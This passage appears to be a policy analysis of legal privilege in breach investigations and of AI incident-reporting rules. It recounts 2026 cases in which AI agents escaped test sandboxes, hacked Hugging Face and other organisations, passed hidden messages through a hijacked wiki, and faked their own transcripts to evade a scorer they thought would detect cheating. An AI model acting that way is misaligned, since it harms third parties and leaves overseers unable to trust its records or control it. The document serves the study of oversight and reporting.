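Insurers almost never received written findings. Regulators' success in getting information depended partly on how much power they had over the company. One lawyer always complied with requests from the SEC, while many lawyers thought requests from the Federal Trade Commission were not worth complying with. A state insurance regulator usually got answers because it could threaten to revoke an insurer's licence. Another regulator rarely obtained a report, but often did not need one to establish that a company had broken the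 law.

Lawyers were more likely to refuse requests from external auditors than requests from insurers or regulators. One auditor asked whether attackers had reached the system that held a client's financial records. The lawyer answered that they had not, but gave no evidence. An AI auditor without a contractual right to written findings could get the same treatment.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. Their sample leans towards firms that work for insurers and leaves out companies' own lawyers. The interviewees also had a financial stake, since investigators can earn money from reports and lawyers from running investigations. The evidence that lawyers discourage written reports is stronger than the evidence that this weakens security, because the lawyers were describing their own practice, whereas nobody measured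 whether companies without a report suffered more attacks later.

### A privilege that does not depend on lawyers

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for responding to cyberattacks. An attack would trigger it no matter who ran the investigation, so a company could put an engineer in charge. The privilege would cover discussions among the company's staff and with outside experts. The company could also share its findings with a regulator, insurer or auditor without losing the privilege against plaintiffs. US courts currently disagree about whether showing a privileged document to a regulator gives plaintiffs a right to see it too.

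The privilege would not cover security work done before an attack, because the interviews gave little evidence that fear of disclosure discouraged it. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Application of Attorney-Client Privilege and Work-Product Protection* (2020), by a working group of US lawyers, had proposed a privilege that did cover earlier work, but that courts could override if the other side showed a substantial need for the material.

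On its own, a new privilege would make it harder to hold careless companies to account. Schwarcz and colleagues would therefore require companies to report all severe cyber incidents, not just those affecting critical infrastructure. They also suggest a separate system for collecting evidence, in which automated tools would copy server logs and disk images for regulators and plaintiffs. The payment card industry already has something similar. After a breach of card data, an industry-certified investigator must establish the facts and share the findings with the industry's standards council.

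An AI version would need a clear event to start it, such as an agent reaching an outside system. If every odd test result started a privileged investigation, a developer could keep most of its safety testing confidential.

### What courts have ordered companies to hand over

When a court orders a company to disclose documents about an incident, companies' lawyers may avoid creating similar documents next time. *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022) describes how the retailer Target kept some findings confidential after hackers stole 41 million payment card numbers in 2013. Target ran two investigations, one to find the cause and one to help its lawyers. In 2015 a court let Target withhold the results of the lawyers' investigation from plaintiffs, who could still obtain the results of the other.

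Shumaker still recommends two investigations, but the lawyers interviewed for the 2023 study considered running two mainly to protect privilege too expensive and unnecessary, so none of them did. Target needed an investigation for the card companies anyway.

Capital One lost its case to keep an investigation report confidential in 2020, despite following what was then standard practice. After a theft of data on 100 million customers, its law firm directed an investigation by the security company Mandiant and received the report first. The court asked whether the bank would have commissioned essentially the same report if no lawsuit had been likely. It decided that Capital One had not shown that it wouldn't have, partly because the bank already had a contract with Mandiant and had shared the report with managers and technical staff.

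According to Schwarcz and colleagues, lawyers responded by showing reports to fewer employees, hiring investigators who had never worked for the client, or doing without a report. An investigator who does not know the company's network has to learn it while attackers may still be inside.

The law firm Clark Hill, which had been hacked, told a court in 2021 that it had run two investigations, as Target had. The judge found that only the investigation supposedly done for legal purposes had produced a full report, which contained pages of security advice and had gone to the firm's computer staff and the FBI. Clark Hill had to hand it over. The ruling gives companies a reason to leave recommendations out of a lawyer's report and to keep that report from the people who would carry them out.

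Later that year, the convenience-store chain Rutter's lost a similar dispute. Its lawyers had hired investigators to find out whether a breach had occurred. The court decided that an expected lawsuit was not the reason Rutter's commissioned the report, and that a report of facts was not legal advice. Under that reasoning, the earliest technical findings, which a company needs to decide whether to report an incident, are among the hardest to withhold. A cautious lawyer might respond by asking investigators to deliver those findings orally.

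Australian courts apply a "dominant purpose" test, which requires a document's legal purpose to outweigh every other purpose. The telecoms company Optus failed this test in 2024 over a report by the consultancy Deloitte on a large data breach. Clayton Utz's *Hand em' over! Lessons from Medibank on maintaining legal professional privilege* explains that Optus had shown that the report had a legal purpose, but not that this purpose was dominant.

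The health insurer Medibank had mixed results in a similar case. After hackers stole customer data in 2022, its lawyers hired Deloitte under a letter stating that the "dominant purpose" was to help them give legal advice. But Medibank had told investors that the review would help it learn from the attack. It had also shown the draft terms to the financial regulator, APRA, which suggested changes about the root cause and security weaknesses.

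The Federal Court of Australia, in *McClure v Medibank Private Limited* (2025), rejected Medibank's claim of legal privilege over three Deloitte reports, including one on the root cause of the hack. Medibank kept narrower reports confidential, such as those on dealing with the hackers, according to Allens' *Mixed results in Medibank class action on privilege claims over investigation reports* (2025). A full bench of the same court refused leave to appeal in *Medibank Private Limited v McClure* (2026). It held that courts must determine a report's purpose objectively, so the honest beliefs of executives and the wording of a lawyer's letter are not decisive.

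The Medibank rulings could discourage companies from publicly promising to learn from an incident or letting a regulator help set the questions for an investigation, because plaintiffs can use either as evidence that the investigation's purpose was not mainly legal. An AI developer that invited a regulator to shape its inquiry would take the same risk.

In 2019, hackers took data on millions of customers of LifeLabs, a Canadian medical testing company. The privacy commissioners of Ontario and British Columbia finished a joint report in June 2020, but LifeLabs objected to its publication, claiming that parts of it came from privileged documents. An Ontario court rejected this claim in 2024, holding that a company cannot make facts privileged by putting them in a document for its lawyers. The commissioners had known the facts throughout, but they could not publish the report until November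 2024, more than four years after finishing it.

These rulings give plaintiffs access to existing reports, but they may also lead companies to write fewer reports in future. Courts can do little about this, because they cannot order a company to disclose an analysis it never wrote down.

### In-house lawyers in the EU

Privilege is narrower when the European Commission investigates a breach of competition law. A 1982 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice limits it to communications with an independent lawyer who is qualified in the European Economic Area, and only if they were made for the client's defence. In a 2010 case involving the chemicals company Akzo Nobel, the court confirmed that lawyers employed by a company do not count as independent. National authorities follow their own countries' rules, some of which protect communications with in-house lawyers.

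The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it could argue that the same limits apply to its inquiries, although no court appears to have decided this. If the limits apply, the Office could demand a memo that a developer's in-house lawyer wrote about an escaped agent, and perhaps one by an American law firm without European-qualified lawyers. Shumaker advises multinational companies to send such communications through outside lawyers, which could bring those lawyers into an AI investigation even earlier.

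### The case for confidentiality

People investigating a failure need to be free to suggest explanations that may turn out to be wrong. In one case described to Schwarcz and colleagues, a chief executive immediately concluded that attackers had got in through the head of IT's computer, but timestamps later showed that the attack began before anyone compromised that computer. If every early guess could be used in court, staff would make fewer of them. Companies also need candid advice on whether the law requires them to report.

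Several safety systems protect people who report candidly without relying on lawyers. US pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA's aviation reporting system within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident or they have had another violation in the past five years. This deadline rewards prompt reporting, whereas most AI reporting laws rely on penalties.

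A 2005 American law lets hospitals send their analyses of medical errors to specialised patient safety organisations. Courts and regulators generally cannot demand those analyses, but the law does not make patients' medical records privileged or excuse hospitals from other reporting duties.

CIRCIA, the US law on reporting cyberattacks, takes a similar approach. Once its final rule is in force, plaintiffs will not be able to obtain a company's report or use it as evidence, and regulators will not be able to punish a company using information obtained only from the report. These protections will not cover the company's logs and other existing records. If a company fails to report, CISA can subpoena it and pass the information it obtains to prosecutors and regulators.

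Secrecy has different effects depending on who cannot see the information:

| Arrangement | What regulators can see | What people suing the company can see | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged investigation in the US | Facts and required reports, but not the analysis | Facts and logs, but not the analysis | Whatever the company chooses to publish |
| AI incident report in California | The whole report | The law sets no specific limit | An annual summary without names |
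| CIRCIA report (final rule pending) | The whole report, with limits on using it for punishment | Logs and existing records, but not the report | Anonymised findings |
| Analysis sent to a patient safety organisation | Generally not the analysis | Medical records, but not the analysis | Anonymised findings, if published |
| Report to NASA's aviation system | A version without names, except for crimes and accidents | The version without names | The version without names |

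A regulator can warn other companies about a danger while keeping the source confidential, so keeping a report from the public need not put anyone at risk. Keeping it from plaintiffs makes it harder for injured people to prove their case, which may be acceptable if they can still get the logs. Keeping the cause from the regulator is much harder to justify, because it may leave nobody outside the company able to warn others. Ordinary legal privilege can keep the cause from the regulator, but CIRCIA prevents this for any information a company must report.

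### Preserving evidence of AI incidents

European AI law covers evidence in more detail than American law does. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The provider does not need their permission, but the notice gives them a chance to ask for a copy first. If engineers retrained a model without keeping a copy, the failure might be impossible to reproduce. However, Article 73 will have little effect before December 2027.

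Developers that have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must keep records of a serious incident for at least five years, and their incident reports must include a root cause analysis. A signatory could keep its lawyers' advice confidential, but it could not comply with the Code by reporting only what happened.

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) argues that the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. The criticism fits California's law, which gives Cal OES no power to demand an investigation or a follow-up report. LawAI recommends requiring developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years.

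Federal prosecutors may put some pressure on companies to keep records. A Justice Department memo of 3 December 2026 tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did and of the human instructions, decisions and warnings around it (Robinson 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). The memo also covers "zero data retention", in which an AI provider does not store what users type or what the model answers. The memo creates no new legal duty, so it will matter mainly to companies that expect a criminal investigation.

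Claiming privilege can create a duty to preserve evidence. US law requires a company to keep relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and work-product protection also depends on expecting a lawsuit. A developer that claims this protection from day 0 will find it hard to justify deleting logs on day 10.

In the hospital case, the developer deletes logs after 30 days. If one of the earlier escapes happened 20 days before day 0, its log would be deleted on day 10. The developer would save the log by stopping deletion on day 0, but not by waiting until day 15, when engineers discovered the earlier escapes. The duty to preserve evidence mainly protects people who sue, though, and a court can usually punish a breach only if there is a lawsuit, so a regulator needs a preservation rule that applies even if nobody sues.

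### How short deadlines interact with privilege

A short deadline can force a company to disclose facts before its lawyers have organised an investigation, as happened at Medibank. It can also bring lawyers in sooner, as it did there, because the company needs legal advice on whether it must report.

Medibank hired its lawyers on 12 October 2022 and told investors and two regulators about the incident the next day. It did not hire Deloitte for the disputed reports until 15 November, so the regulators had the first facts a month before that review began. Medibank could not withdraw those facts by later claiming privilege.

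Chambers' *Red card for privilege defence* notes that Medibank kept privilege over expert reports prepared for advice on mandatory notifications under Australia's privacy law. Such reports could show when a company knew enough that it had to notify the regulator. If an AI law's deadline ran from the date a developer "determined" that an incident had occurred, the best evidence of that date might be in a privileged document.

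Fear of lawsuits is probably a bigger reason than short deadlines for lawyers to take over investigations. Outside lawyers already directed 49% of the investigations that the security company CrowdStrike carried out in 2020, when many American companies had weeks to report a data breach. Some insurers' emergency phone numbers connect a client directly to a law firm. The fall in written reports that lawyers described followed a court ruling on privilege, not a new deadline. However, no study has compared investigations under different deadlines.

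Short deadlines make delays caused by lawyers more serious. Schwarcz and colleagues heard that drafting a contract between the client, the law firm and the investigators could hold up the response. A one-day delay would use up a third of a 72-hour reporting period. A company could sign a contract with investigators in advance, but this can weaken a later claim of privilege, because courts may treat an existing contract as a sign that the investigation is ordinary business.

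A report's required contents may affect what companies write down more than its deadline does. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that when the GDPR or US health privacy law requires a company to document its findings, the lawyer's firm writes a separate report instead of using the privileged one. Legal requirements can therefore produce a written record even when lawyers run the investigation, but the record need only contain what the law requires. California requires a short description of an AI incident, so a developer there does not have to report the cause to the state in writing.

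A better rule would require developers to submit a short early report of the facts and to preserve logs from the moment the reporting period begins. They would later have to explain the cause in a follow-up report, which the regulator could read but plaintiffs could not use as evidence. Lawyers would still have reason to edit that report carefully, but they could no longer leave the cause out.

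## Who was told about the AI failures of 2026, and when

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the attack within days, without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI admitted its role soon after. Several other AI failures from that spring and summer stayed hidden for months, and outsiders revealed some of them. The Hugging Face breach is the best documented, but most of the dates come from OpenAI, the company whose delays are in question.

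### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

According to a technical report that OpenAI published in August, one of its teams noticed around 26 May that agents were reaching the internet without permission and leaving each other messages on an internal server meant to supply them with software packages. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning. Staff traced the scanning to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.

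Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and caused an outage. The next day, staff opened a security incident, found signs of an administrator-level break-in and took the server offline. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw the agents had exploited, and on 7 July OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

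Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July instead, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

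On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI to discover a wider intrusion into its own systems. The following day, its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials they had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own attacker, which led OpenAI to link the two incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Two people gave Reuters a different account, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. They said OpenAI realised its role on 16 July, after Hugging Face's announcement. If they are right, the company took five days rather than one to tell the public.

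Both companies later added to their first notices. Hugging Face initially reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, and said it was still checking the effect on customers. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, later corrected its account of how long the attack lasted, and on 30 July corrected what it had said about other organisations' involvement. Hugging Face's first notice was still useful because OpenAI could compare it with its own findings.

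OpenAI gave its Black Hat talk on 5 August and published its technical report on 26 August. Willison's timeline of the talk lists the agents' first internet access in May and the July outage, but it doesn't mention that staff had noticed the May activity or received the June alert. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported those warnings when the technical report came out, 36 days after OpenAI's first announcement. A regulator enforcing a reporting deadline would have needed those facts most, because they help establish when the company knew of the problem.

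### When OpenAI told the authorities

OpenAI probably told the European Commission on 20 or 21 July. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before making them public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials gave no date. OpenAI says it made the link on 20 July and announced it the next day, so if both accounts are true, it told the Commission between those two events. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but gives no date either.

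In the United States, law enforcement heard from the victim first. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack until after the FBI had been notified, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reports that, according to a White House official, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed.

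None of these accounts gives the date OpenAI first told a US authority or identifies who briefed Kratsios. An official who read the news would have known of OpenAI's role by 21 July anyway. A private notice could still have helped if it contained details missing from the announcement, such as the warnings in May and June.

### Deadlines from the outage and from the link

Suppose a law had required OpenAI to send an authority a first report within 72 hours, 5 days or 15 days. The due date depends on which event starts the clock:

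| Trigger | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage of the internal server, 4 July | 7 July | 9 July | 19 July |
| OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face, 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

Counting from the link instead of the outage postpones every report by 16 days, which is more than the 12 days added by extending the period from 72 hours to 15 days. A company with 15 days from the outage would therefore have to report four days earlier than a company with 72 hours from the link.

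OpenAI went public on 21 July, so no deadline counted from 20 July would have made the first news come earlier. If OpenAI knew on 16 July, however, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 19 July, two days before the announcement. An authority would have needed internal messages or testimony to decide whether to count from 16 or 20 July.

If the deadlines had run from the outage, the 72-hour and 5-day reports would have been due before the agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July, and the 15-day report six days after they had finished. This timing is the strongest argument that a short deadline might have prevented harm, although that depends on what the early report would have contained.

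On 7 July, OpenAI would probably have described a compromised internal server and a flaw that it had already fixed. According to its report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand why the agents' messages to each other mattered. An authority given that description would have had no reason to warn Hugging Face.

If a form had included a question about whether any agent had reached the internet, the leaders might have had to check with other teams, including the one that had noticed such access in May, and could have given a more useful answer. The Irish data protection authority addressed a similar split in knowledge in its Twitter decision, holding a company responsible for a delay within its own corporate group. If any employee's knowledge legally counted as the company's, OpenAI's reporting period could have started around 26 May. Even a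 15-day report would then have been due around 10 June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face.

That trigger has a drawback. On 26 May, staff had seen agents break a test's rules but had no evidence of serious harm to anyone. An authority that wanted reports of such events would have to accept many about events that led to no serious harm.

### Which rules applied in July

California has a 15-day reporting deadline, but an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local reported. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force.

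*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that, of California's four categories, only the one for models that deceive their developers could have applied.

The July analysis could not establish whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR, an evaluation group, later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case that they were being deceptive. California's law excludes safety evaluations only if they are designed to provoke deception. This one measured hacking ability, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED states that it does.

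The hardest condition to meet is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena note that a company may need to investigate before it can judge this. California's officials took their position more than two weeks before METR published its findings about the logs.

In Europe, lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's reporting duty covered this breach. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably did not, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, agrees with LawAI that the duty did apply, because GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe.

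OpenAI had also signed the Code of Practice, which allows 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Counted from 20 July, the deadline was 25 July, which OpenAI met if the Commission officials are right. The AI Office could also ask whether the administrator-level break-in that staff found on 5 July was itself a reportable breach. If it was, and staff already knew that agents were responsible, the report was due on 10 July, the day before agents entered Hugging Face.

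The Commission could have done little to enforce the deadline in July, before its powers to investigate and fine took effect. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff, 38 of them on its AI safety team. The Office later sent its information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays Euronews reporting.

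For an event like this one, Arnold and Llerena would accept a simple notice first and a thorough report after the company has dealt with the problem. This approach suits the period after 20 July, when Hugging Face had already contained the attack and an explanation mattered more than speed. It suits early July less well, because the agents were still active and nobody outside OpenAI could have stopped them.

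### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. They made roughly 18,000 posts over two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers found the posts. Reuters linked the posts to OpenAI on 4 September, and the company confirmed the incident the next day.

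By then, OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks, Reuters reported. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said that the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour and that the company was working with dozens of regulators worldwide. In *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Constantin (2026) points out that none of the deadlines in the Code of Practice clearly fits agents that behave in unintended ways without causing measurable damage.

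News reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the AI Office. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but refused to say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Such reports are confidential, so nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can check whether the company filed one or, if it did, whether it filed before Reuters' story or because of it.

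### RubyGems and the Australian health portal

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers download software written in the Ruby language. On 11 September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

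A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. That would be consistent with its decision to report the Hugging Face breach, the most severe of its known incidents. On 16 September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster and disclosed further cases.

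On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), written by the Associated Press, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. The government said that the portal held combined data about health spending and that the agent had not accessed personal information.

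A formal reporting deadline would have solved only part of this problem, because OpenAI's earlier notice to Australia had gone to a general public inbox.

OpenAI reviewed its agents' behaviour and found that they had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of several US government bodies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission. It found no evidence of a breach. But on the day OpenAI disclosed this, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

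### Intrusions at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Like OpenAI, it told the European Commission before it told the public. Other companies soon made disclosures of their own.

Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a test and hacked another company. Irregular, the startup running the test, said the cause was the same fault in its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. According to Reuters, OpenAI disclosed in early August that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let OpenAI's agents connect to the internet too. OpenAI also described a separate incident during an evaluation involving the UK's AI Security Institute.

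Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. In one case the model guessed passwords, and in the other two it found credentials in a public code repository. Irregular had also been running those tests.

Reporting laws that apply to each developer separately are poorly suited to a problem at a shared contractor. The AI laws in California and the EU require developers to report, but neither clearly requires a testing company to do so. A duty to warn clients, like the one contractors have under the GDPR, would let one warning reach every developer that uses the same test environment.

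The known cases compare as follows:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July, according to OpenAI | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| German wiki | Spring | Weeks before 5 September, according to Reuters | OpenAI's role on 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
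| RubyGems | May | By 18 September | 11 September | Independent researchers |
| Australian health portal | 18 June | Before it notified Australia | By 30 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Before 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's three intrusions | May | By the time of the newspaper's inquiry | By 30 September | Google, after the inquiry |

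The public learned of OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face breach eight days after the attack ended, but didn't learn about RubyGems for more than three months. The difference probably has much to do with who the victims were. Hugging Face noticed an attacker, shut it out and called the police, whereas nobody was likely to raise an alarm about a dormant wiki.

Victims do not always notice quickly. The Philadelphia police had a false tip from Anthropic's model for at least two months before they heard about the incident.

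### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The allegation concerns how OpenAI protected its tests, not how quickly it reported their failure.

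California would struggle to claim that OpenAI missed the reporting deadline in the state's AI law, because the state's own emergency office had said that the breach did not have to be reported. The warnings in May and June may matter more to the safeguards claim, because a company that had seen agents reach the internet without permission will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen a later escape.

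Alabama's attorney general also sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and attorneys general from several other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. Those documents could show when particular employees understood what the agents were doing, a question OpenAI's published timeline only partly answers. If the documents reach court, the public may learn the answer through a lawsuit about safeguards rather than through a reporting law.

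### What the publicised cases can and cannot show

GovAI infers that reporting laws have important gaps because the public learned of the recent incidents only from researchers, AI companies, the victims and government evaluators. California and the EU keep incident reports confidential, which weakens this inference, since an authority could receive a mandatory report without the public hearing of it. California's statement about Hugging Face and the Commission's statement about RubyGems are better evidence of gaps, because both come from the authorities that would have received the reports.

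Outsiders cannot yet check how California's system is working. The state's emergency office will publish its first summary of incident reports in 2027, according to CalMatters (2025), and may redact what companies call trade secrets. At the August hearing, the chair of the assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

The known cases are also a biased sample. An agent that breaks into another company or posts on a public website leaves traces that outsiders can find, but one that misbehaves inside its developer's network may not. In July, KQED warned that silence from Google and Meta did not mean they had no similar failures. Meta disclosed one within weeks, and Google later confirmed three intrusions that had taken place in May.

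OpenAI appears most often in the list, but that does not show that its agents misbehave more than other companies' agents. After July, researchers, journalists and several governments were examining the company, and it was reviewing its own records.

The delays in the table are probably too short to represent AI failures in general. Suppose ten failures happen in May, five of which surface after three months and five after two years. Someone counting in December would see only the first five and calculate an average delay of three months, although the average for all ten is 13.5 months.

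These cases also cannot show whether a shorter deadline would have made companies report sooner, because in most of them it is unclear whether any deadline applied.

Even a few cases can test the wording of a law. A definition that requires death or injury would cover none of the incidents in the table. One based on unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would cover Hugging Face, the Australian portal and the intrusions by Anthropic's and Google's models. It could miss RubyGems if OpenAI's account is correct, and the wiki if taking over an abandoned site that anyone can edit doesn't count as unauthorised access.

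## What independent auditors have learned and published

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let three outsiders examine some of its records, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's own report. They learned a great deal about what the agents had done, but they did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings because they had agreed with the company not to.

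### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes three visits to OpenAI's offices. The first, from 29 to 31 July, was supposed to be the only one. OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators asked how OpenAI had built this set and pointed out its gaps. OpenAI invited them back on 5 August and again on 15 August, when it gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search.

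In total they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left on an internal server. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. The extra data and interviews helped them correct some of their mistakes. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of the agents' project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had been handing out work to the others.

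Wijk and colleagues tested whether the larger set was complete by looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each of 100 random messages. They estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. An auditor needs two overlapping sets of records to run this kind of check, because a single set chosen by the company would not show what is missing.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were using the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to The Decoder, when OpenAI first announced its role, it said the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had received impossible tasks, and they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify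 them for cheating.

The agents therefore looked for ways to falsify those transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, although all the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. This also matters for oversight. Guarding test answers is enough to stop an agent from stealing them, but an agent that can rewrite its own logs can damage the evidence auditors and regulators rely on.

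OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. Agents had administrator access to its servers by 19 July, so they could have changed or deleted messages before then. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had been required to preserve records from the 4 July outage onward, there might have been earlier copies to compare.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), far more than three people could read. The investigators used AI agents to read them instead. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One described an attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project but did not make clear that the attempt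 was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that Sol had lied to them.

### What the investigators agreed to leave out

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. That excluded the unauthorised internet access that its staff had noticed in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The alert of 27 June fell within those dates, but the investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its own inquiry. Their findings would do little to help a regulator establish whether OpenAI had missed a reporting deadline. OpenAI disclosed the early warnings in its own report, which Wijk and colleagues did not see before publication or check.

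The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose during training. The investigators could not run experiments on the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had closed off access to it after the incident. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset.

OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained the internal model. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they noted in the text. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

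They also acknowledged that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had influenced their judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, has less reason to worry about this because the law gives it access whether or not the airline agrees.

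### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had already examined several companies before the breach. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and approved what METR could disclose. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved across the major AI companies. An auditor can publish evidence of such failures even when no law requires the companies to report them.

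In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

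The reviewers had read an internal version of the risk report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review therefore know that the withheld examples count against the monitoring, but they cannot judge how strongly, or whether any of the examples should have been reported as incidents.

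Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report, so they could not look for problems that Anthropic had left out of that version too. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing its comments but did not alter their conclusions.

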